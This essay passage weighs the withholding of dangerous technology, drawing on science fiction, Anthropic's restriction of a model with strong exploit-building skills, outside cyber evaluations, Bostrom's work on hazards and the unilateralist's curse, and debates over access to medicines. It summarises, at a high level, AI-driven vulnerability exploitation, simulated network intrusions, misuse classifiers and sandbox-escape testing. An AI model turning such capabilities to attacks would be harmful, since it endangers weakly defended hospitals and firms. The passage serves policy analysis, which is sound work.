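Araman explains his reasons only after his threats fail. The past begins an instant ago, so a chronoscope set to a hundredth of a second ago shows the present. With one at home, anybody could watch anybody else, even in the dark. Foster says at once that he won't publish. But his uncle Ralph Nimmo, a science writer, sent the plans to half a dozen outlets more than a day earlier, hoping to take the blame and save his nephew's career. Nimmo expects that five hundred people will know how to build the device within the week.

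Araman's policy fails because he cannot explain it. Anyone who hears why the government hides the chronoscope also learns the most dangerous thing about it. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Officials therefore have to invent other reasons and maintain the waiting list and the false bulletin to support them. Potterley sees through the excuses because he badly wants to use the machine and none of them satisfies him. Once he and Foster know that the government is lying, they guess that it is suppressing research out of bureaucratic habit. That guess is sensible in their society, and Araman's threats make it more convincing. It also makes publication look like a duty. Nimmo knows even less, so he treats the affair as a threat to his nephew's job.

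The true reason persuades Foster within minutes, but he needed to hear it before Nimmo posted the plans. Araman might not have been able to tell him safely, because he would have had to pick out the people likely to rediscover the device and trust each of them, and he had misjudged Potterley as a harmless history professor.

Secrecy had also left Araman's department unaware that Foster's branch of optics could make a chronoscope cheap to build. Foster tells Araman that the sciences depend on one another, so stopping one part means stopping everything. Araman concedes this in theory, but replies that his office has held the technology at its original level for fifty years. Potterley's stubbornness and some bad luck end that record, and a reader could fairly conclude that the policy had been working until then.

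Asimov gives Araman a bitter last word: "Happy goldfish bowl to you, to me, to everyone". But Araman admits that his staff sometimes break the rules and spy on people with the machine, and he has just used it to search through six months of Foster's and Potterley's lives. *"The Dead Past" by Isaac Asimov* (2023), a review on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, asks whether privacy isn't already dead if the government can do this. Privacy is already dead for the people Araman chooses to watch, but most others still have some until Nimmo's plans get out. Though no one in the scene mentions it, a chronoscope in every home would also let citizens watch Araman's office.

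### *The Physicists*

Johann Wilhelm Möbius, the hero of *The Physicists*, works alone, unlike Araman, who has a government's support. The play, by the Swiss writer Friedrich Dürrenmatt, opened in Zurich on 21 February 1962. Möbius has made discoveries in physics that could destroy humanity. To stop anyone from taking them seriously, he lives in a private asylum and pretends to be mad, claiming that King Solomon appears to him.

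Two other patients, who call themselves Newton and Einstein, are physicists spying for rival powers, and both want Möbius's work. Each of the three men kills his nurse to protect his secret. Möbius's nurse, Monika, loves him and believes in his discoveries, and he strangles her as she tells him that their train is about to leave. He never wanted to hurt anyone, but he has decided that the world's safety depends on his staying in the asylum.

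When the spies reveal themselves, Möbius tells them that he has burned his manuscripts. He argues that physicists have become too dangerous to be free, and persuades both men to stay in the asylum with him for good. Then the director, Mathilde von Zahnd, tells them that she copied everything before he burned it and intends to profit from it. She is the only person in the building who is really insane, and she believes that Solomon appears to her too. She had sent the nurses to the three men expecting the men to kill them, so the men are now locked in the asylum and would be considered murderers outside it.

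Matlack (2012), in *The Physicists at Fifty*, connects the hero's name to the Möbius strip, a twisted loop whose two apparent sides are one. He finds the same pattern throughout the play, where people who look like opposites turn out to be the same, and the lovers are also the killers. His reading also fits the asylum, which was supposed to keep the manuscripts from the powerful but instead lets von Zahnd get them.

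*The Physicists* also alludes to Bertolt Brecht's play *Life of Galileo*, according to the synopsis *Die Physiker; The Physicists*. In the later versions of Brecht's play, Galileo condemns himself for surrendering his knowledge to the authorities. Möbius refuses to surrender his knowledge to anyone, but someone takes it from him.

Dürrenmatt added 21 short notes to the play, and Jurga (2011) reprinted them in *Friedrich Dürrenmatt* in the weeks after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Dürrenmatt writes that he starts from a story, not a thesis, and that a writer has thought a story through only when it has taken its worst possible turn. He says chance brings about that turn, and that people who plan carefully suffer most from it because it can lead them to what they were trying to avoid. The last notes are more political. He writes that the content of physics concerns physicists but its effects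 concern everyone. Only everyone together can settle what concerns everyone, he argues, and an individual who tries to settle it alone must fail.

On this account, Möbius's mistake was to decide alone, and a better hiding place or a more honest doctor would not have saved him. But Dürrenmatt doesn't show what Möbius should have done instead. If Möbius had published, both spies' governments would have had his discoveries at once, and nobody in the play represents the "everyone" who might have agreed on what to do with them. Dürrenmatt also says in the notes that he doesn't begin with a thesis, but his claim that any attempt to decide alone "must fail" is a sweeping thesis, and he had already committed himself to the worst ending he could find.

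### *The Peace War*

In *The Peace War* (1984), by the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the people who withhold a discovery succeed at first. A California laboratory has invented a machine that encloses things in "bobbles", spheres of force that nothing can enter or leave. The laboratory's managers use it to seal away the world's armies, weapons and governments. They call themselves the Peace Authority, and they do end war between nations. For a reader in 1984, when thousands of nuclear missiles were ready to launch, that was an enormous benefit.

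Fifty years later they still rule. Their power depends on being the only people who can make bobbles, so they forbid anything that might help anyone else make one or build a comparable weapon. They ban large sources of energy and most biological research. Plagues have killed much of humanity, which gives them an argument for restricting biology, but the ban also takes away medicine. Wili, the boy genius at the centre of the book, has a wasting illness that only outlawed biologists can treat.

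The Authority tolerates small electronics, and a loose community of inventors called the Tinkers becomes much better at making them than the Authority's own engineers. Paul Hoehler, who invented the bobble and has spent decades in hiding, works with them on a generator that needs far less power. Time stops inside a bobble, which bursts after some decades and releases the people inside alive, but the Authority believes that its weapon lasts forever and that those people are dead. The Tinkers use what they have learned to defeat the Authority.

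Vinge's point about monopoly holds even if the Authority's founders sincerely wanted peace. They would still have needed to suppress one related technology after another, because any of them might produce a rival. Araman is in the same position when he promises to start steering research in optics as well as neutrinics. Vinge does make it easier to side against the Authority by giving it stagnant science and mostly likeable enemies. But the Authority had at least prevented invasions, and he gives this some weight in "The Ungoverned", a 1985 sequel in which a state sends its army into a neighbouring region that has no government.

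### What a story can prove

The secret escapes in three of these four works, but that isn't evidence of how often real secrets escape. A dangerous discovery that stays safely hidden gives a novelist very little to write about, and Dürrenmatt's rule about the worst possible turn practically excludes such an ending. Authors also decide what the secret's keepers are like. Readers know that Araman means well because Asimov wrote him that way, but they have no such assurance about a real official who claims to have a good reason he can't disclose.

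Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, was tired of hearing about *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* whenever he tried to discuss advanced AI. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that films affect people's judgement even though few would openly cite one as evidence. He thought people start from the film and adjust, usually too little, or half remember it as something that has already happened.

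He argued that even careful science fiction is a poor forecast, because a storyteller has to choose what happens next and cannot give probabilities for many possible outcomes. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely to come true. *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem because its team published estimates alongside the narrative, but readers will probably remember the story better than the estimates.

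Yudkowsky's objection is convincing when someone uses a story to show what will probably happen, but less so against other uses. In *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002), the American philosopher Noël Carroll defended literature as a source of moral knowledge against the complaint that fiction contains no evidence. He pointed out that philosophers' thought experiments contain none either, and philosophers don't reject them for it. A thought experiment describes an invented case so that people can find out how their concepts apply to it, and sometimes they discover that they had been treating two different things as one. Carroll thought novels could do the same, often by presenting characters who have a virtue to different degrees, so that readers who compare them understand the virtue more clearly.

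"The Dead Past" shows that a ban can fail even when officials have a good reason for it. Araman has such a reason, but the people he needs to restrain do not know it, and Asimov needs only one coherent case to make the point. Möbius assumes that nobody will have his work if he refuses to share it, which is true only if he controls every copy. The Peace Authority's defenders would have to explain why people who were right to seize a weapon in an emergency are still entitled to it fifty years later. These points do not depend on how likely the plots are.

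An author can still mislead by choosing the case. Asimov leaves out citizens who use the chronoscope to check on their government, and Vinge has his rebels win without much harm to bystanders. A reader can test a story's lesson by changing a detail and seeing whether the lesson still holds. Suppose Nimmo had waited two days before sending out the plans. Araman would have explained himself, Foster would have agreed to keep quiet, and the chronoscope might have stayed secret for another fifty years. Readers of that version might well admire Araman's policy, but they would still learn that a ban can fail when the people it restrains don't know the reason for it, because Foster was ready to go to prison until he heard the reason.

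## The case for withholding

In "The Dead Past", Araman could not defend his ban without revealing the most dangerous part of the secret. Anthropic could defend its restriction of Claude Mythos Preview more easily, because it could say that the model was unusually good at breaking into computers without showing anyone how to do it. It published its reasons the day it announced the restriction. Supporters of withholding can cite those reasons, tests by people outside the company, and a more general argument that philosophers worked out years earlier.

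### Anthropic's reasons for restricting Mythos Preview

In security, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can misuse. An exploit is a working method of misusing one, such as a file that takes over any computer that opens it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, and an attacker needs both. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview largely because the model had both, according to the company's *System Card* (2026). Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, who work on security at Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026) that their greatest concern was the model's ability to turn flaws into the components of an attack and then join these into a complete one.

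An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding flaws but could rarely use them. Given flaws in Firefox that Mozilla has since repaired, it produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced 181 in a repeat of the experiment. That number is less impressive than it looks, because almost every successful run used the same two flaws and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attacker can do after getting in. But when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

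Anthropic also worried about who could use these skills. Some of its engineers, who had no formal security training, asked the model one evening to find a way to run code on someone else's machine, and had a working exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues report that the model built one elaborate attack on the Linux operating system in under a day, for less than $2,000. Anyone with a modest budget could therefore do work that once needed a rare specialist.

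Anthropic chose to withhold the model mostly because of concerns about hacking, and its own rules didn't require it to. It stated in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of published commitments on handling dangerous models. The company judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low. It thought this was true of new kinds of chemical and biological weapons even if it released the model to everyone, though it was very uncertain about that.

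Anthropic also expected the restriction to be useful only for a time, because it thought other developers would soon have comparable models. In the meantime, it wanted to improve its classifiers, programs that watch a model's exchanges for signs of misuse. The classifiers sort suspicious requests into three categories: those that are almost never innocent, such as writing a computer worm; those that are sometimes innocent, such as building an exploit; and those that are usually innocent, such as looking for flaws. Anthropic monitored its approved partners without blocking them, but in a public model it planned to block all of the first category and much of the second.

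### What outside testers found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, including capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

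Each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation, but a real attack links many steps across several computers. AISI therefore built two simulated networks. The first, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The second, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial site. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview, along with results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

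| AISI test | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones" (company network) | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower" (industrial site) | Not completed | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but was not sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Other outside testers, whom Anthropic does not name, found that the model discovered no new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

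Some supporters of the restriction claimed more than this evidence supports. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi predicted chaos if anyone with a credit card could use the model, because attackers would have new exploits for essentially all the software on Earth. AISI's tests support a narrower but serious fear. Hospitals, schools and small firms often have weak defences, and an attacker who can't get into a bank can still do them a lot of harm.

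Analysts disagree about which of Mythos Preview's skills was new. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* identifies the main advance as finding unknown flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks the evidence of an advance is much clearer for building exploits. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

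The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for its partners' usage at the time, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

How much the restriction achieved depends on which side of this disagreement is right. If the model's main advance was in writing exploits, Anthropic kept a new capability from attackers while defenders still had public models that could find flaws well. If the advance was in finding flaws, the many defenders without access also lacked the tool they most needed. Epoch AI's view seems better supported, and it fits what Anthropic's own researchers said had worried them.

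### Why waiting keeps a choice open

The general argument for withholding is that attackers can often use a capability sooner than defenders can. An attacker needs one working exploit, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair, test it, send it out and wait for the owners of the affected machines to install it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, software makers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious reports first to avoid swamping the maintainers.

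A repair can even help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview build exploits given only a flaw's public identifier and the published code change. People who are slow to install an update may be in more danger than before the repair existed.

Carlini and colleagues don't expect attackers to keep this advantage, because they think AI models will follow the same course as fuzzers, which feed a program random input until it crashes. Security researchers once worried about fuzzers, and attackers did use them, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge caution for the years before defenders catch up. That period could be much longer in biology, because vaccines can't be distributed as quickly as software updates.

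A company that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back if release turns out to be a mistake. If it isn't sure whether release is safe, it can withhold the weights and decide later with better information. Economists call the value of keeping a decision open "option value".

Even a developer who expects release to do more good than harm can have reason to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model would bring a benefit of 20 if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it is not, and that the developer puts the chance that it is unsafe at 10%. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, which is better than the 0 from never releasing it. But suppose also that six months of testing would establish for certain whether the model is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefit by a quarter, to 15. The developer would then release the model only if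 it were safe, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9 × 15 = 13.5.

The argument fails if the developer learns nothing and repairs nothing during the six months, then releases the model anyway. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 15 − 0.1 × 100 = 3.5, less than releasing at once. The argument also requires that the loss from a mistake be hard to undo. A developer can switch off a hosted model when trouble starts, and if that reduces the loss from 100 to 30, immediate release is worth 15, more than waiting.

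The case for withholding is therefore strongest for model weights, which Anthropic was not considering publishing for Mythos Preview. But switching off a hosted model doesn't remove the exploits people have already made with it. A few weeks of open access could give attackers a stock of exploits that stayed useful until every affected machine had been updated.

Delay also harms the people whom the model would have helped, so a supporter of withholding needs to say what the delay is for and what would end it. Anthropic's condition for release was better safeguards, and nine weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that also covered sensitive biological questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarks on how quickly the company had moved on from its view that no existing safeguards were sufficient. For a supporter, this is how a temporary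 restriction should end. It does not prove that the restriction prevented any attacks, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model in April.

### Bostrom on dangerous knowledge

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote three papers that people often cite in favour of withholding, but each supports it less firmly than those citations may suggest.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorted dangerous information, such as Araman's secret, into types. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, are a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no details, since a capable physicist who learns only that a nuclear bomb is possible has reason to search for a way to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. A model's weights and the exploits it produces are data hazards.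 Anthropic withheld these, but its announcement that an AI could produce such exploits may still have encouraged others to build one.

Bostrom listed these harms without trying to weigh them against the benefits of information. He wrote that in many cases "the best response is no response", because ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He also warned that trying to suppress an idea can make it more attractive, that secrecy policies have often served special interests, and that outsiders have good reason to be sceptical when insiders ask for secrecy. He ended by describing one response that would restrict some research and another that would keep inquiry free, and said it was not easy to tell which was better.

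His discussion of military research raises a difficulty for companies that build a model and then withhold it. If secrecy can keep a country only about one generation ahead of its enemies, inventing weapons faster won't increase its lead, and both sides will just get more destructive weapons sooner. An AI company whose rivals soon catch up may be in the same position. Withholding the model limits who can use it for a while, but building it may already have sped up everyone else.

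In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness, including openness about source code, scientific results, safety techniques and a developer's goals. He thought that more openness would mostly do good in the short term, and that openness about safety and goals was probably good in the long term too. He was more worried about openness about code and science, because it could leave the leading developers so close together that none could slow down for safety without being overtaken. But he also saw that openness makes it harder for one group to monopolise AI, and he did not conclude that developers should close their work. His worry applies more to publishing a model's design, which OpenAI declined to do with GPT-4, than to selling access to a model whose design stays secret.

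Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could make a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have watched everybody, and among billions of people some would have wanted to set one off.

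Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at stopping dangerous individuals and getting countries to cooperate. He does not claim this is true, only that nobody should be confident it is false. The hypothesis gives limited support to withholding by a single company, because someone else can develop the same technology later. Bostrom looks mainly to preventive policing and global governance for protection, and acknowledges that both could do great harm in the wrong hands. Anthropic did not think Mythos Preview was a technology this dangerous, since it judged the risk of catastrophe to be low.

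### The unilateralist's curse

If one company waits, another may still go ahead. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take some action on everybody's behalf. Each judges whether the action would do more good than harm, and each may be wrong. The action happens if even one of them favours it, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

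Suppose that five developers each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and that each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe and releasing it. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%, even though none of them is reckless or greedy.

If one of the five becomes careful enough never to make this mistake, there is still about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9^4) that at least one of the other four releases the model. The careful company has given up its sales to reduce the danger by only seven percentage points.

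The remedies aim to make the outcome depend less on the most optimistic judgement. The developers can share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. If they cannot talk, each can treat the fact that the others could have released such a model but have not as evidence that its own estimate is too hopeful. Sensible bidders at an auction reason in a similar way, because the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. The developers can also agree to follow a group decision, such as a majority vote, even when they disagree with it. In the example, a majority vote would release the dangerous model only if at least three of the five developers were wrong, and the chance of that is below 1%.

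The 41% depends on the developers making independent mistakes. But they hire similar people and use similar tests, so they may all overlook the same danger. If they were always right or wrong together, the chance of release would be 10%, and a vote would not reduce it. Competition can make release more likely, since one release gives rivals a commercial reason to follow.

The curse can also count against withholding. Suppose that the model is safe and useful, that each of the five has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, and that any one of them can block its release. The same arithmetic then gives a 41% chance that the public goes without it. The argument supports deciding together, and a group that does so will sometimes decide to release.

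In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had by May finished "The Last Ones" as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had in April, though a newer version of Mythos Preview was ahead again. Anthropic's caution could not stop a rival from reaching a similar level, but it might still influence what the rival did next. Two groups followed OpenAI's lead on GPT-2, much as Bostrom and his colleagues recommend. But they gave up little money by waiting, while companies competing for customers in 2026 had much more to lose.

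### Marketing, or a shortage of computing power

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it. As with GPT-2, sceptics said that Anthropic was exaggerating, and they had some evidence. A Mythos Preview scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. GPT-5.5 seemed about as capable as Mythos Preview on several tests, and its launch did not lead to a disaster. Carlini and colleagues admitted that outsiders would struggle to verify some of their claims, because the team could not describe unrepaired flaws.

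Outside tests answer much of this. Curl was an unusually hard case because specialists had checked it for years and other AI tools had already scanned it. The scan also tested the model's ability to find flaws more than to exploit them. Epoch AI also found that some comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others had used tests both models nearly completed, so they could not show which model was better. Mythos Preview was clearly ahead on newer, harder tests of exploit-building, and Epoch AI concluded that its abilities were not just hype. Simon Willison, a programmer who was not an approved user, found the security risks credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

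Anthropic might also have restricted the model because it didn't have enough computing power to serve everyone, and the published evidence doesn't rule this out. The company planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, which suggests that the model was expensive to run. Limiting access to about fifty organisations, then releasing the model more widely some months later when it might have had more machines, would suit a company that could not handle millions of users.

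Defenders of the company reply that the restriction cost it money. For nine weeks Anthropic did not sell what was probably the strongest model in the world, or any public version of it, and it gave its partners free usage. A company only pretending to be worried would have had good reason to sell. But if Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the extra customers, it gave up much less revenue than it appears. The publicity may also have been worth a good deal to a company that sells to large businesses, and the free usage introduced some of the largest to the model.

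None of this evidence can show why Anthropic restricted the model. AISI and Epoch AI measured what the model could do, and their results would be the same whether Anthropic acted from caution, for publicity or because it lacked computing power. The company's statement that its own policy did not require the restriction doesn't settle the question either. A supporter can take it as proof that Anthropic was more careful than it had promised to be, while a sceptic can reply that a voluntary restriction is easy to time for commercial advantage. The company may well have had several reasons.

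A decision to withhold can be right even if the company made it partly for publicity, because the danger to a hospital with weak defences is the same either way. The motive matters more for predicting what the company will do next time. If Anthropic held Mythos Preview back mainly because it lacked computing power, it would have less reason to hold back the next model once it had enough, even if the safeguards were not ready.

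## The case for sharing a beneficial technology

Most of the people who had to wait for a public model as strong as Mythos Preview had no plans to attack anyone, and some would have used it for medicine or engineering. Supporters of withholding can regret that loss and still think it justified. But they often overlook the question it raises of whether the maker of something useful may keep it from people who need it. Philosophers have argued about this mainly in the case of medicines.

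### Nozick's medical researcher

The American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a medical researcher who makes an effective new drug from common chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick held that the researcher does not wrongly deprive patients who can't meet those terms, because the chemicals remain plentiful and anyone else may buy them. He compared the researcher to the only surgeon able to perform some operation. The surgeon must eat to stay alive and work, but eating a little of the available food doesn't give everyone a claim to his skill.

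Nozick took the underlying rule from John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Locke thought that people come to own unowned things by working on them, provided they leave "enough and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. On a strict reading, nobody may take so much that others lose the chance to acquire such things for themselves. Nozick preferred a weaker reading, which allows others to lose that chance as long as losing the free use of those things doesn't leave them worse off. An owner who does leave them worse off can still satisfy the proviso by compensating them.

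The proviso rules out some refusals. A person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. He also may not charge whatever he likes if he owned one of many water holes and the rest dried up through no fault of his. Nozick added in a note that the case would be different if his hole still had water because of precautions he had taken. Travellers are just as thirsty either way, so Nozick's test is whether the owner has taken something they would otherwise have had, not need alone.

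An AI company looks more like the researcher than like the owner of the water hole, because copying text to train a model leaves the text available to others. But advanced chips and electricity are scarcer than the researcher's chemicals, and a company that bought up most of the world's supply could not claim, as he can, that others can still get the same materials.

Nozick also wanted patents to expire. If someone independently invents a patented thing, the patent can stop him from using his own work, which makes him worse off. But once people know of an invention they rarely try to reinvent it, so nobody can tell who would have succeeded. Nozick therefore suggested that a patent should last roughly as long as it would have taken someone else to make the discovery without knowing of the first. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on one test within weeks, so by that standard an exclusive right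 to that skill would have been very short. But a company that merely withholds a model claims no exclusive right. Its rivals are free to build the same thing, and Nozick would object only if the company got a government to stop them.

He denied that anyone may force the researcher to help, but as Cohen (1986) pointed out in *Self Ownership*, he did not deny that people may blame the researcher for refusing.

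Nozick admitted that he had not worked out the baseline against which to compare people's actual situation. The patients are no worse off than if the researcher had never lived, but much worse off than if he had sold the drug at cost. Other philosophers have drawn far more radical conclusions from similar premises. *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*, for example, uses a version of the proviso to argue that nobody has ever come to own a natural resource.

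### Rescue and access to medicines

The philosopher Peter Singer would find the researcher's excuse irrelevant. In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), he argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do it. A passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond should wade in to save the child, even though it will ruin his clothes. He did not push the child in, and the child is no worse off than if he had never passed by, but almost nobody thinks this excuses him from helping. By the same reasoning, the researcher should sell his drug cheaply if that would cost him only some of his profit.

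Drug companies reply that nobody would pay for research if inventors had to give away whatever turned out to be valuable, so future patients would suffer. This is a good argument for paying inventors, but it does not justify refusing to supply patients once somebody has offered to pay.

A developer who fears a catastrophe can accept Singer's principle and still withhold the technology, because a catastrophe is of comparable moral importance. The developer has to show that the danger is real, and a wish to stay ahead of competitors would not justify withholding. It should still give whatever help it safely can. In *The Policy*, the keepers would gladly give such help, but SIGMA declines.

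The German philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks that describing help for the poor as rescue understates rich countries' responsibility. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) and later essays on medicines, he argued that these countries actively harm the poor through the rules they impose. The World Trade Organization requires its members, with exceptions for the poorest, to grant twenty-year patents on medicines. Until 2005, Indian companies could legally copy drugs that were under patent elsewhere and sell them for a fraction of the price. If a patient dies because the law forbids a willing manufacturer to sell her a cheap copy, governments have not only failed to help her but also stopped someone else from helping.

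Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis proposed a Health Impact Fund to pay inventors another way. A company could choose to sell a new drug everywhere at about the cost of making it, and governments would pay the company according to how much the drug improved people's health.

Pogge's charge doesn't fit a company that keeps its model to itself but leaves others free to build their own. It fits the US Commerce Department better, at least in June 2026, when the department cut foreign customers off from Claude Fable 5 although Anthropic wanted to serve them. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's "Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid" (1993) discusses a similar difference. A boy who plugs a leaking dike with his finger, then gives up and goes home, lets the town flood, but someone who drags him away does something worse. The department may still have been right if the danger was great enough, but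 it needed a stronger reason than a company needs for declining to start a service.

A developer that withholds a beneficial technology is therefore usually failing to help. That changes if the developer helped create the danger, as Anthropic may have done by building and announcing Mythos Preview. If it did, the hospitals that attackers might target had a stronger claim on Anthropic's help than a child drowning in a pond has on a passing stranger's.

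### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlens, a French family who settled in England in 1569, kept the obstetric forceps secret for over a century. Peter Chamberlen the Elder, who died in 1631, probably invented them, according to the Science Museum Group's *Chamberlen-type obstetrical forceps*. Their two curved blades grip a baby's head and help draw it out during a difficult birth. In such births, other practitioners commonly fastened hooks in the child's head.

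The family carried the forceps to births in an ornate box and kept them out of sight, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a series from the University of Houston. By later accounts, they also blindfolded the mother and allowed nobody else in the room. They kept the secret mainly for money. Several generations profited greatly from it while also proposing to reform midwifery, according to Hektoen International (2025). In 1634 the inventor's nephew, also named Peter, asked the king to organise midwives into a corporation, but the College of Physicians rejected the plan.

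The Chamberlens were willing to disclose the secret for a price. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris, hoping to sell it, and tried to deliver a patient of François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician. The woman was very small, and rickets had deformed her bones. Phillips recounts in *Men-Midwives of the past* that Chamberlen failed and ruptured her uterus, which killed her. The family sought a patent in the 1680s but did not get one. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, describes a petition to the House of Commons that was among their papers. Its writer lamented the many deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted at revealing a safer method for a sum of money. Hugh is thought to have sold the secret to a Dutch obstetrician in 1692.

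The forceps became common knowledge in the 1730s, after two English practitioners, Edmund Chapman and William Giffard, described such instruments in print. In 1813 the occupants of the Chamberlen family's old house in Essex found the original tools under the floor, which settled who had made forceps first.

Phillips wrote that the Chamberlens "will never be forgiven". Under Nozick's theory they wronged nobody, since they left other people free to invent forceps, but the kind of patent Nozick had in mind would have expired generations before 1730. Singer would condemn them outright, because they could have saved lives by giving up some income.

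Historians can't say how many lives the family could have saved by sharing the forceps earlier. Nobody recorded how often births went wrong in ways that forceps could have fixed, or how the family's own patients fared. Doctors were also slow to use the instrument once they had it. *The Forceps*, an article from 1869, complains that the influential Thomas Denman had taught doctors in the late eighteenth century to wait until the head had rested low in the birth canal for six hours. *Forceps Delivery during the Last Fifty Years* recalls an 1858 speech in which another doctor, Tyler Smith, protested that his British colleagues still performed craniotomy, breaking the baby's skull to remove it, four times as often as the Germans.

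An earlier disclosure might therefore have saved few people at first. The 1869 article does report that deaths among mothers at a Dublin hospital fell as doctors used forceps sooner and more often, but the hospital may have improved in other ways. It is reasonable to believe that some women and children died because of the secret. Secrecy also kept other people from improving the design. In 1878, White observed in *The Obstetrical Forceps* that later practitioners had made many changes that greatly increased the instrument's usefulness.

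### What a delay costs

The Chamberlens had no catastrophe to fear. A developer who does can compare the lives that a delay costs with the lives it may protect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would speed up medicine so much that withholding it for six months forgoes 25,000 lives, and that a catastrophe caused by its misuse would kill 5 million people. If the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*, it saves *d* × 5,000,000 lives on average. It breaks even when

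*d* = 25,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.005,

or 0.5 percentage points. If the delay lowers the risk by more than that, withholding saves lives on balance.

Gated access reduces the harm from the delay. If approved hospitals and laboratories use the model during those six months and preserve 60% of the benefit, 10,000 lives are lost to the delay, and it breaks even at 0.2 percentage points.

Gating probably protects people less than complete withholding does, because an approved user may misuse the model or lose control of an account. Complete withholding leads to 15,000 more deaths, so it is better only if it lowers the risk by at least 0.3 percentage points more than gating would. If the chance of catastrophe was only 0.3% to begin with, complete withholding would lead to more deaths than it prevented even if it made the model perfectly safe, unless the delay had some other benefit, such as what the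 developer learned by waiting.

Nobody can measure a change of half a percentage point in the chance of something that has never happened. One competent expert might put the reduction at 0.1 points and another at 1 point. Withholding loses 20,000 lives on balance under the first estimate and saves 25,000 under the second. A developer who gave both experts equal weight would expect withholding to save 2,500 lives, far too small a margin to inspire confidence. The benefit of release is also uncertain, because a new drug still has to pass clinical trials, and six months of faster discovery may not bring it to patients six months sooner.

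The calculation also treats a death that a developer causes by releasing a model as equal to one that it fails to prevent. Many people think causing a death is worse. If it is twice as bad, the break-even point falls from 0.5 to 0.25 points.

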